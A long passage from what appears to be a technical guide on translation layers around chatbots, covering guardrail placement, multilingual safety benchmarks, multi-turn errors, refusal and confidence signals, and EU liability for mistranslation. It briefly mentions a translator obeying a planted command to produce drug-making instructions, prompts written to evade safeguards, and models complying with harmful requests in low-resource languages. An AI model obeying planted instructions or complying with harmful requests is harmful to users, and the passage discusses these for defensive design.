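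Builders can replace "the same intent" with "the same safety label", which a classifier can check. Ant Group rechecks every translated training example for its guardrail, *SingGuard* (2026), because translation may weaken harmful intent or change the label. But, as noted earlier, a mistranslated dose usually leaves the label unchanged, so this clause guarantees much less than one requiring the same intent.

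M's contract is no easier to verify. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guardrail that advises the answering model instead of blocking requests. The guardrail must recognise at least a share 1 − α of harmful requests, and the model must follow the advice at least a share 1 − β of the time. The paper proves that the risk with advising is at most β higher than with outright blocking. The proof is sound, but it defines α in terms of the "unknown" set of truly harmful requests, so people must still decide which requests belong in that set to measure α.

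*CONTINUITY* (2026) sets a stricter condition for chains of AI components. Each component must either preserve every detail that matters for security or justify any change with independently verified evidence. A translator changes every word, so it would need such evidence for the whole message.

Even an incomplete contract can expose a gap before a user encounters it. In the earlier example of a caller in Nepal who receives an American helpline number, every model could satisfy the contract above. M needs the caller's country, but no clause requires T1 or anything else to supply it.

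### Four places for a guardrail

A guardrail can read the conversation at four points.

| Text it reads | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Harmful intent that translation would remove, including local slurs and names | Anything that goes wrong later |
| Translated request | Harmful intent that survives translation | Harmful intent that translation removed |
| English reply | Harmful advice, however the user worded the request | Errors by T2, and sensible answers to the wrong question |
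| Final reply | Harmful content that T2 added | Missing warnings, unless it can also read the English reply |

Most guardrails work best in English, so checking the translated request is convenient, but the guardrail then receives the same text as the answering model. If the translator has turned a question about how to contaminate a well into one about what contaminates wells, both will probably miss the harmful purpose, even if they come from different companies. A guardrail on the English reply would probably miss it too, because the answer would look educational. Only a guardrail on the user's original message checks the request before it is translated.

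A translation error can also cause a guardrail to block a harmless message. In the earlier example where *davā* became "pesticide", a guardrail on the English request might block the parent's question, while one on the Hindi message would be more likely to let it through.

Only a guardrail on the final reply checks the text the user will see. It could catch drug-making instructions that an outbound translator produced after following a planted command. But it classifies text as safe or unsafe, so it may pass a reply whose translation omitted the warning "do not give her even half a tablet".

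Using all four guardrails would catch more harmful conversations but also interrupt more harmless ones. If each guardrail wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, the four together wrongly flag between 5% and 20%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

### Multilingual guardrails in tests

Whether a guardrail should check the user's message or its English translation depends heavily on the guardrail. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several guardrails on English prompts and on Google's translations of them into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, such as Thai, Lao and Burmese. The larger of two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard detected 58.78% of harmful prompts in English and 49.63% in translation. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 59.74% to 29.4%.

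Even a perfect translation into English could therefore add at most about 9 points to LlamaGuard's score and about 30 to that of OpenAI's service. Both would still miss about two in five harmful prompts.

The researchers' own guardrail, SEALGuard, detected 97.23% of harmful prompts across all ten languages, including prompts written to evade safety measures. When it flagged a prompt, it was right 98.90% of the time. This suggests a specially trained guardrail checking the user's message can do much better than a general one checking English text. However, SEALGuard was trained on 5% of the same collection of prompts, and both its training and test translations came from Google, so its detection rate is likely to be lower on messages that people write in Lao themselves.

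HaloGuard's results favour English for some languages. The table shows error rates for the smaller version in the developers' multilingual test.

| Languages | Harmless prompts flagged (%) | Harmful prompts missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 22.9 | 2.0 |
| Hindi and other Indic languages | 68.5 | 5.8 |
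| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7 | 8.7 |

The paper's text compares these rates with a 4.3% false-alarm rate from a separate set of English tests. By that comparison, the guardrail does badly in every other language. The 22.1% in the table is probably a fairer baseline, and by that measure only the Indic and Southeast Asian languages stand out. A version five times larger still flagged 60.7% and 52.6% of harmless prompts in those two groups. The developers attribute the problem to limited training data.

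Such a rate would make the guardrail useless for blocking messages in Hindi. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are harmful. The guardrail would catch about 9 of them, but it would also flag 678 of the 990 harmless ones. On perfect English translations, it would flag about 219 harmless messages, which is still far too many for most services. The builder would need a different threshold or a different guardrail.

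In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) measure the *cross-lingual consistency score*, the share of prompts that a guardrail labels the same in English and in another language. A builder might want this consistency from any guardrail. The *MrGuard* guardrail became more consistent, especially on harmful prompts, although the researchers had not trained it for consistency. A high score doesn't mean the labels are right, since a guardrail that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent.

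Accuracy therefore matters more. On one set of multilingual prompts, MrGuard's F1 score was 97.41 in the five languages it was trained on and 96.15 in other languages. WildGuard, which was trained on English data, scored 74.81 and 50.77 on the same groups. MrGuard also did well on prompts that mix languages, as many bilingual people do in chat. Its score fell from 98.22 in English to 96.68 on mixed prompts. The score of Aegis 2.0, another guardrail trained on English data, fell from 86.69 to 45.59.

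All these tests concern requests. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* is a rare test of guardrails on replies. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 versions, and three guardrails judged the answers against a written policy. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, also scored the answers.

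A guardrail called Glider scored many answers differently when only the language of the policy changed, even though both versions had the same meaning. Between 36% and 53% of its scores, depending on the model that wrote the answers, changed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. In five of six comparisons, its average scores were closer to the human ones with the English policy. Some of the changes may be random, because the researchers ran Glider only once.

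FlowJudge, another guardrail, changed its score by that much in at most 3.3% of cases. It was also lenient, and more so in Farsi. Humans gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 3.55 out of 5, while FlowJudge's average was above 4.6. Its scores may have been stable only because it approved nearly everything.

The guardrails also invented evidence. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it. When an Iranian in Milan asked how long he had to appeal against an asylum rejection, the three models gave deadlines of around 15 and 30 days. FlowJudge could not look up the law, but it called an answer "clear, actionable, and factual". In a pipeline, a guardrail like this could approve a deadline that T2 had changed.

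Some advice is dangerous only for certain users. Telling someone to contact their embassy is harmless if they are a tourist, but it could expose a political refugee to persecution. A general guardrail would probably allow this advice at any of the four points.

### Conversations with several turns

In a longer conversation, the answering model and the user have different records of what they have said. M's record usually contains the English translations of the user's messages and its own English replies. The user has her own messages and the translated replies. If T2 leaves one medicine out of M's list of three and she asks about "the second one", M may answer about the medicine that was missing from her list.

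If all three stages succeed in 91.3% of exchanges and failures are independent, only 58% of six-turn conversations contain no failure. However the failures overlap, at least 46% of conversations contain none. Both figures assume that a mistake in one turn doesn't make the next turn worse.

Haznitrama and Oh tested machine-translated conversations of six turns between simulated speakers of Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Overall, translations did not get worse from turn to turn. But each translator scored lower on a checklist for the whole conversation, which included consistency between turns, than on the checklists for single turns. When it could read the earlier turns, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 94.3% on single turns and 93.1% on the whole conversation. Meta's dedicated translator NLLB scored 45.0% and 40.7%. The checklists contain different criteria, so the gap does not measure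 accumulated error alone.

The design could also hide the accumulation of errors. In the main test, the speakers followed a fixed script, so a mistranslated question couldn't lead to a wrong answer. Haznitrama and Oh also ran live conversations, and the scores stayed close to the scripted ones, but they tested only two translators this way, both strong.

Errors in the conversation history can make a model's answers less accurate. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) found that models became less accurate over several turns partly because of mistakes in their own earlier replies. With an error-free history, they did better than when they answered the final question alone. Errors relevant to the question did the most damage. The histories in that experiment weren't translated, but a mistranslated symptom in a user's first message is also an error relevant to the question.

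A good score on questions asked all at once doesn't predict how well a model copes when the same information is spread over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared the two conditions in systems that search documents; despite its title, it isn't about translation. Llama-3.3-70B was 5.1 points ahead of a Gemma model on complete questions but lost its lead when the information arrived in pieces.

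The translator may need the conversation history too. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it". If a user asks about rats and then asks how much poison would kill "it", a translator that reads only the last message may translate the pronoun as "him". Haznitrama and Oh found that access to earlier turns helped Flash-Lite modestly, by 1.3 to 2.4 points in the three language pairs where the effect was significant.

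Long conversations can also exceed the translator's input limit. In *Efficient Multilingual Dialogue Processing via Translation Pipelines and Distilled Language Models* (2026), the answering model could process 256,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the translator could process only 2,048. The system cut off very long conversations before they reached the model, and it sometimes lost track of who had said what.

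Repeated translation does the most visible damage. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested fairly small language models by having them translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation and there was an explosion.

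In Llama's translations of news, facts disappeared about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. Chains that mixed French and Thai and used two models kept about 6% of the facts after ten rounds. Stricter instructions reduced the loss, and so did lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. With the temperature almost at zero, the loss through French levelled off after two rounds.

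A chat service normally translates each message once, so these results greatly exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. The risk is higher if the service stores the conversation only in the user's language and translates it into English again at every turn. M then reads its own earlier replies after they have been translated out of English and back, and a limit of "four times in 24 hours" may become "every four hours". A service that keeps summarising its own translated summaries would be closer to the experiment by Mohamed and colleagues.

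Guardrails also have to deal with long conversations, because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. HaloGuard's developers propose checking overlapping sections of a long text and flagging the whole text if any section looks unsafe. A 10,000-token text needs about four checks. If each had an independent 22.1% chance of a false alarm, the guardrail would flag 63% of harmless conversations of that length.

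### Finding the model at fault

When a conversation goes wrong, the builder needs four texts to find out why: the user's message, its English translation, the English reply and the translated reply. A bilingual reviewer can read them in order and look for the first mistake. In a voice service, the reviewer also needs the recording, since the transcript of the user's message may be wrong.

The first mistake isn't always the cause, because a later model may have recovered from it. A more reliable method is to replace one suspect text with a correct version and rerun the rest of the pipeline. The four-condition experiment described earlier uses the same idea, but to measure average losses rather than explain a single failure.

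*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) extends the method to earlier turns. The researchers gave models spoken conversations in ten languages, then replaced either the earlier recordings or the latest one with a correct transcript. For the two models that struggled most with speech, correcting the earlier turns helped more than correcting the latest one in every language. The comparison is uneven because the researchers replaced several earlier recordings but only one current one, and the other models showed no consistent pattern. The result still suggests that a reviewer who checks only the last exchange may blame the wrong text.

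Sometimes no single model is at fault. In the example of the local drug name, the builder could fix the failure by having the translation model explain the name or by using an answering model that recognizes it. Replacing either model would make the conversation safe, so the test would identify both as causes.

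## Design measures that preserve refusals and uncertainty

A service can keep a translator from distorting a refusal by not translating it. The service sends the answering model's decision to refuse as a code, separate from the text, and shows the user a message that native speakers wrote in advance. It can handle the model's confidence the same way. Other measures reduce translation errors, catch them or remove the translator.

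| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate refusal signal | Refusals that read like "I don't know", weakened warnings | Writing messages in every language | Reasoning |
| Separate confidence level | Hedges that disappear or mislead readers | Calibration and user tests in every language | Reasoning, plus tests of its parts |
| Original message alongside the translation | Inbound mistranslation | Longer input, occasional confusion | Tests with mixed results |
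| Term dictionary | Garbled names and specialist words | Constant upkeep | Reasoning and a few examples |
| Holding back low-scoring translations | Severe mistranslation | Delay, good translations held back | Tests, mostly discouraging |
| Showing users their question | Speech-recognition errors | An extra step for the user | Reports from one field trial |
| Original audio for experts | Speech-recognition errors | Privacy | One reported case |
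| Human review | Any error the reviewer can see | Time | Tests |
| No translator | All errors of the translation layer | A model that is good in the user's language | Tests of accuracy, fewer of safety |

### Refusals as a separate signal

Commercial models already supply part of this signal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier stops one of the newer Claude models, the developer's program receives a normal response labelled "refusal". The response contains no text if the classifier acts before the model has written anything. It may name a policy area, such as "bio" for biological harm. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Streaming refusals*, told developers to write their own message to show the user. A translated service can use a message that native speakers have checked.

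However, the label covers only the classifier's refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. The codeine refusal described earlier would probably arrive this way, and a program that checked only the label would send it to the translator like any other reply.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes an interface feature that lets a developer define a form for the model to fill in. If the model refuses for safety reasons, the interface flags this by putting the refusal in a separate field.

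A yes-or-no field is still too crude for many replies. In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a user asks GPT-5 for the exact electrical settings to ignite fireworks. GPT-5 declines to give them, but points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. OpenAI trained the model to give partial answers like this one. The form therefore needs more options, such as "answer", "partial answer", "refusal" and "don't know", and separate fields for warnings and referrals. OpenAI's feature ensures that a completed form contains only permitted values, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

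Builders should also check that the reply is complete before translating it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate code for replies cut off at the length limit, and checking for it takes almost no work. In the codeine example, the instruction to call emergency services comes last, so a cut-off reply could lose it and still translate into fluent text.

### The codeine refusal with and without the signal

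Without a separate signal, the outbound translator receives the whole English reply to the father who asked about codeine for his two-year-old and can weaken any part of it in the ways shown earlier.

With the signal, the answering model instead fills in a form with codes. The service replaces each code with a sentence that doctors and native speakers have already approved. The codes and messages here are invented.

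| Field | Code | Message in the father's language |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refusal | "This service will not give a codeine dose for a child." |
| Reason | Opioid, young child | "Codeine can dangerously slow a young child's breathing." |
| Warning | Give none | "Do not give her any codeine, not even part of a tablet." |
| Alternative | Children's paracetamol | "Give the dose on the label, no more than four times in 24 hours." |
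| Referral | Emergency if taken | "If she has already taken codeine, call this number now." |

The service adds the emergency number from its own settings, so a caller in Nepal doesn't get an American one. A voice service can play recordings of a human speaker, which also removes speech synthesis and its delay.

If failures are independent, removing the last stage raises the share of safe exchanges from 91.3% to 95.1% under the invented success rates used earlier. This gain applies only to replies that the approved messages fully cover. The inbound translator can still change "codeine" into another medicine. The father would then receive a well-worded answer to the wrong question, and the wording might make him less likely to doubt it.

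A single general message, such as "We can't help with this request", would be much easier to prepare, but it would drop the warning and the emergency advice, which matter more to the father than the refusal. For him, a slightly faulty translation of the full reply could be safer. General messages suit requests such as writing malware, where the user needs only the refusal.

Most of the work of writing the specific messages happens once. Forty messages in 12 languages make 480 texts, which would take about 134 hours to translate at 16.8 minutes each, the average for professional translation in the hospital study described earlier. Short messages should take less time, but doctors must also approve them and someone must keep them current.

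When a translation error causes a false refusal, asking the user to reword the question or sending the model the original message is more likely to help than trying another model. Anthropic suggests sending a refused request to another Claude model, which will often answer it. But if the inbound translator has mistranslated the name of a child's medicine as that of a pesticide, the second model receives the same mistake.

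Anthropic also tells developers who continue with the same model to remove or reword the refused message, because the model will otherwise keep refusing. In a translated chat, the user still sees that message on screen and may refer back to it.

### Confidence as a fixed level

The answering model, or a program that checks it, can label each important claim with a confidence level such as "low", "medium" or "high". The service then shows wording for that level that has been tested in the user's language. The translation model never handles the hedge, so it can't turn "some evidence" into "demonstrates".

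The confidence level has to reflect how likely the answer is to be correct. A model's own report of its confidence is a poor source for this, as the experiment with 94% average confidence suggested. A service can instead measure how consistently the model answers a repeated question, as Liu and Cohan did, though this multiplies the computation required.

Whatever the source, the builder needs to check how often answers at each level are right. Researchers often use *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

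ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 60% of answers have an average confidence of 90% but are right 80% of the time, and the other 40% have an average confidence of 50% but are right 30% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points.

A model's calibration depends on which language it reads. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both. On hard knowledge questions in Urdu and Yoruba, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 28.6% with the original alone to 44.6% with both versions, but its confidence scores became less reliable, with calibration error rising from 12.8 to 17.6 points. A builder should calibrate confidence levels on the same kind of input that the live service uses.

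The wording of uncertainty needs its own test, which could follow Rathi and colleagues' experiment by showing people answers at each level of certainty and recording whether they rely on each answer or look it up. If Japanese users read "I think" as politeness, the service can use a plainer message, such as "This answer may be wrong. Check before you act." Stating the probability as a number may also help, as it did for readers of climate reports. The claim that these changes make chatbot users safer is an inference from those studies.

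### Giving the model both versions

An answering model can detect disagreements between the user's original message and its English translation if it receives both. Sachdeva and colleagues recommended providing both after running the cataract chatbot at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, and ASHABot already did so. However, ASHABot's small pilot comparison showed no clear advantage over providing the original Hindi alone.

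For a service that already translates, the useful comparison is between giving the model only the English translation and giving it the original as well. In Mitra and Agrawal's results, adding the original raised accuracy in six of 12 comparisons, lowered it in four and made practically no difference in two. Qwen3-4B, tested in Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili, had both the largest gain, 11.9 points on the knowledge questions, and the largest loss, 6.7 points on a reading test, so a second version of a text can evidently make a small model less accurate.

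This experiment shows the measure's drawbacks better than its benefits. The English text came with the test questions, so it contained none of the live translation errors that the original text is supposed to reveal.

The extra text adds relatively little computation for a model that reasons at length before answering. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B read an average of 289 tokens per question and wrote 9,251 without a translator. Doubling the input would add about 3% to the total number of tokens. The measure helps little with a language the model can barely read, such as Inuktitut.

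### Dictionaries of known errors

A dictionary corrects words that a service is known to get wrong. Ramjee and colleagues started ASHABot's dictionary with four pairs, one of which changed "Anna" back to "Antara", a contraceptive. Sachdeva and colleagues propose a larger one covering common errors in several languages.

Dictionaries can also connect everyday words to the terms in English manuals. *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a Bengali farm chatbot that links local names for rice blast to *Pyricularia oryzae*, the fungus that causes it. The search then found the right manuals. The paper tests the method on only a few representative questions, so the result illustrates how the method works but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

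Automatic replacement fails when the user really does mean a woman called Anna. A language model given the dictionary as a list of likely errors could use the rest of the question to decide which meaning is intended. The same technique could preserve hedges when the answer is translated for the user. A French entry could recommend *pourrait* for "may" when a sentence describes a possible benefit, and *peut* when it gives permission. These refinements are based on reasoning rather than tests.

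### Holding back doubtful translations

A service can score each translation automatically and block any that score below a threshold. It might then try another translator, ask the user to rephrase, or send the text to a person.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 translated replies contain a serious error. A threshold that catches 30 of them but also stops one in ten good translations will hold back 125 replies, 95 of which are fine. The other 20 faulty replies will still reach users.

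The available scores may not do even this well, since they correlate only weakly with native speakers' ratings, as noted earlier. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) also reports that screening by similarity of meaning does not reliably predict accuracy from one subject area to another, so a threshold set on general questions might fail on medical ones.

*Translating the Translator* (Agrawal, Feng and Leung, 2026) found that translations sharing less text with the correct English answer were much more likely to lead to a wrong final answer. A live service has no correct answer to compare against, so it can't use this overlap as a filter. Simple checks for missing numbers, the wrong language or a refusal phrase are probably a better place to start, since they target specific faults.

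### Showing users how the service understood them

When ASHABot answered "I don't know," it also returned the transcript, which let some health workers spot errors. However, Ramjee and colleagues did not compare versions of the bot with and without the transcript.

ASHABot's rule misses the more dangerous errors, because a garbled question that still makes sense gets an answer. Under that rule, the farmer whose "mushroom" became "mosquitoes" would never have seen the transcript. Sachdeva and colleagues instead recommend showing the transcript for every voice question. Reading it beside the answer takes almost no effort. Requiring users to confirm the transcript before they get an answer is safer but more tiresome. If the recogniser gets the meaning of 6% of questions wrong, users must confirm about 17 transcripts for each such error. A service could require confirmation only for questions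 about medicines, poisons and symptoms.

Showing users a transcript of their speech lets them catch only speech recognition errors. To let someone who reads no English catch a translation error, the service must translate its English version back into the user's language. This check has the weaknesses of any round-trip translation, but a rice farmer who saw "You asked how to protect your money from flooding" would still notice the mistake.

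Callers who can't read need to hear the question, and pressing a key to confirm is safer than saying a short word such as *sí*. The service also has to keep track of the exchange. The cataract chatbot did not, so when patients supplied details that an expert had requested, they got "I don't know" again.

Some misunderstandings occur because users write in a language other than the one they selected. In the cataract study, 4.46% of questions were in English although the user had chosen an Indian language. The bot correctly handled 77% of messages in an unexpected language or script. Detecting the language of each message would address this mismatch.

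A person who takes over a conversation needs the original recording as well as the text. The nurse-midwives needed both when ASHABot turned "weight" into "devotional song". The cataract chatbot's operators did not store recordings, because a voice can identify a patient. Users should know before they speak that an expert may listen.

### Human review

Review works best before a user needs the text. Professional correction worked well for the Armenian hospital texts described earlier, and the same process suits refusals, emergency advice and common warnings. Reviewers need specific instructions about hedges, because the students who corrected DeepL's French mostly overlooked them.

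Reviewing live replies is much slower. The cataract chatbot answered in about nine seconds and marked its answer as unverified. A doctor or coordinator confirmed or corrected it after an average of 160 minutes. That delay is acceptable for a question about bathing after surgery, but not for one about codeine that a child has already swallowed. The doctors and coordinators left 1.26% of answers to medical questions unchecked, compared with 25.14% of answers about matters such as appointments.

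An expert may also approve a different text from the one the patient reads. Sachdeva and colleagues say the experts worked from translated questions, so they probably approved an English answer rather than the Tamil or Kannada version the patient read. Catching an error in the translated answer requires a reviewer who reads both languages. The study is a limited test of translation because users wrote 1,728 of the 1,992 messages in English.

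Users can also review wording. Pilot users found ASHABot's Hindi "too pure", so Ramjee and colleagues translated 26 replies with both Microsoft's service and GPT-4 and asked for ratings from 1 (very easy to understand) to 5 (very hard). GPT-4 averaged 1.58 and Microsoft's service 1.92, a small difference given how widely the ratings varied. The ratings measured only ease of understanding, so a translation that dropped a warning could still be rated easy.

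### Removing the translator

If the answering model reads and writes the user's language well, the builder can remove the translation layer and every error it causes. In 2024, Intrator and colleagues reported that Google's PaLM 2 models did better without translation in most languages, while Liu and colleagues found that whether translation helped depended on the model and the task.

Newer models have strengthened the case for direct answering. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares each Claude model's scores on a broad knowledge test in other languages with its score in English. The table shows how far each score falls below the English score, in percent.

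| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Hindi | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Swahili | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Yoruba | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 13.0 |

These numbers give a rough break-even point for translating into English. Suppose translating from Yoruba makes a model lose 5% of its correct answers. That is more than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 lose by reading Yoruba directly, so translation would lower their scores. It would slightly help Sonnet 5.5 and clearly help Haiku 5.5. A builder who uses a small, cheap model therefore has more reason to keep the translator.

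In an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the Yoruba scores were 21.1% to 53.9% below the English ones. The test has changed since then, so those scores are not strictly comparable with the current ones, but old advice to translate Yoruba needs rechecking. The current scores come from the highest effort setting, which may be too slow and expensive for a phone service.

Results from other developers' models also favour direct answering in many languages. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested two models on school reading and mathematics questions in 43 languages and found fairly small differences in accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* found that prompts in other languages could match or beat English prompts for answering questions and extracting data from cheques.

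Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways for a small multilingual model, Aya-23-8B, to answer questions about a passage. In the first, the model read the passage and answered directly. In the second, it extracted the relevant facts and answered from those. In the third, it translated the extracted facts into English, answered in English and translated the answer back. The table shows the percentage of 300 answers per language that exactly matched the correct answer.

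| Language | Direct | Through extracted facts | Through facts in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7 | 55.3 | 42.3 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 43.0 | 26.3 |
| Chinese | 62.7 | 51.0 | 23.3 |
| Hindi | 57.0 | 44.3 | 13.7 |

The last two columns isolate the loss from going through English, which ranged from 13.0 points in Spanish to 30.6 in Hindi. Aya did its own translating, so a good translator would probably lose much less. Exact matching also marks correct answers as wrong when they are worded differently. With credit for partial matches, the loss in Chinese fell from 27.7 to 18.1 points, but in Hindi it was still 27.9. But Mazumder and colleagues found that, with other models, translating there and back usually beat answering directly. The quality of the particular translator and model matters more than any general rule.

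In Mitra and Agrawal's reading test, replacing Urdu and Yoruba with English raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 46.0% to 85.4% but left Llama-3.1-8B's at about 44%. The Llama result is puzzling because the model scored 81.8% when English replaced a group of widely used languages, and English text should be equally easy whichever language it replaces.

A service can also translate only when the model seems unsure. When Mitra and Agrawal added English only in those cases, Llama's accuracy in Urdu and Yoruba rose to 55.2% and its calibration error fell from 12.4 to 7.7 points. Qwen reached 71.1%, well below its score when they always added English. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* estimates that its selective method costs less than translating every question.

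Removing the translator saves at least one model call in each direction, but it doesn't always make a service much cheaper or faster. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* found that the cost of Claude's output varied by more than 20% between languages, with Hindi the most expensive, while GPT's hardly varied. Delay often has other causes. Collis and colleagues report that one of the AIEP teams cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, by hosting models in the country and sending smaller audio files. The Bengali farm chatbot, which kept its translator, took 15.6 seconds per question on an older graphics processor.

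The model can still reason in English internally. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in Yoruba substantially lowered their accuracy. A builder should specify the language of the reply but let the model choose which language to reason in.

Accuracy tests don't measure whether a pipeline preserves refusals and hedges. The leading commercial models gave unsafe answers about as rarely in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in widely used languages, so removing the translator should do little harm there. The same can't be assumed for Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba. How often a model expresses doubt may also vary by language. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, the newsletter writer hilaryan (2026) summarises Anthropic research, published in July, in which Claude tended to carry out requests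 in Indonesian without mentioning its uncertainty. A service that answers without translation may therefore still need separate signals for refusal and confidence.

A builder can decide whether to translate or answer directly in each language by adding direct answering as a fifth condition to the four-way experiment described earlier. Native speakers would judge refusals, warnings and hedges as well as accuracy.

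## Who is accountable for a translation error

Even a carefully designed service will sometimes harm someone through a mistranslation. The organisation that offers the service is usually the easiest to hold responsible. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law should also let an injured person claim compensation from the company that supplied the translation model.

Suppose a pharmacy chain in Finland launches a chatbot that answers questions in Somali. A mother asks how much paracetamol syrup to give her feverish son, and the answering model writes:

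> Give 5 ml every four hours if he needs it. Do not give more than four doses in 24 hours.

The outbound translator leaves out the second sentence. She gives him six doses a day for three days, and he suffers liver damage.

| Party | Role in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Translation provider | Runs the English–Somali translator | The translator and its updates |
| Model provider | Runs the model that wrote the English reply | The answering model |
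| Integrator | Software firm that joined the two | Choice of models, checks between them, records |
| Deployer | The pharmacy chain | Whether to offer the service, and under what name |
| User | The mother | Whether to follow the advice |

In a clinic, a nurse might rely on the translation instead. The model provider has the best defence, because the English reply was correct. The mother followed the advice as she received it. The dispute is mainly about the other three.

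### Compensation under EU product law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable without fault, so a claimant must show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A correction, the Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed the cutoff to 8 December. A chatbot launched on or before that date stays under the old directive of 1985 unless someone modifies it substantially. Replacing the translation model might count as a substantial modification if it changed how the service performs and raised the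 risk in a way the builder's first risk assessment had not foreseen.

Each member state also has to pass its own law, and many are late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others, including Finland and Germany, had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). On 1 December, Nicolas told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the new rules would cover apps and AI from 9 December. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Private parties generally can't sue each other under an EU directive until national law puts it into effect, so an Austrian family might have to rely on older rules. The example assumes that Finland's law is in force and that the chatbot launched after it took effect.

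The integrator is a manufacturer because it developed the chatbot. The pharmacy chain is also a manufacturer if it put its own name on the service. The translation provider is the manufacturer of a defective component. All three are liable "jointly and severally", which means the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the firms to divide the cost.

Small changes to the example would change this list. If the chatbot carried only the integrator's name, the pharmacy might count as a distributor. A distributor usually has to pay only if it fails to identify a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. If the translator were free, open-source software from a non-commercial developer, the family could claim from the integrator but not from that developer.

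The translation provider can avoid liability by proving that the design of the whole chatbot caused the defect. For example, the provider might have warned customers that the translator drops sentences from long texts, but the integrator sent it long texts anyway. The provider could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak, since the Seattle hospital study had already shown that machine translation into Somali often goes seriously wrong. Finland doesn't allow it at all, according to Reed Smith.

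The hardest legal question may be whether the directive covers the reply. Its preamble excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. The firms could argue that information injured the boy, as a misprinted dose in a book might have. The family could answer that the fault lay in software that was supposed to translate two sentences but translated only one. The preamble partly supports the family, since it expects software design to prevent hazardous behaviour. Their argument seems stronger than it would be if a chatbot had accurately repeated a mistaken leaflet. The answer is uncertain because no court has applied the new rules yet.

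The directive compensates people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss. A farmer who loses a commercial crop because of mistranslated advice would probably get nothing under it, and neither would someone who misses a deadline for a government benefit. Other national laws may still allow such claims. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent.

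### Disclaimers and forbidden uses

Terms from the translation provider that exclude all liability for errors and forbid medical use would not defeat the family's claim, and neither would a pharmacy notice saying "Translations may contain mistakes." Under the directive, a contract can't limit liability towards an injured person, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The firms might also argue that the mother should have read the bottle, but this may not help them because the injured person is her son. A court can reduce compensation for the injured person's own fault, but not simply because a third party contributed to the harm.

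Contract terms matter much more in disputes between the firms. A ban on medical use could help the translation provider more than a general disclaimer would, because it supports the argument that the integrator's design caused the defect. The ban would help less if the translator also dropped sentences from ordinary messages.

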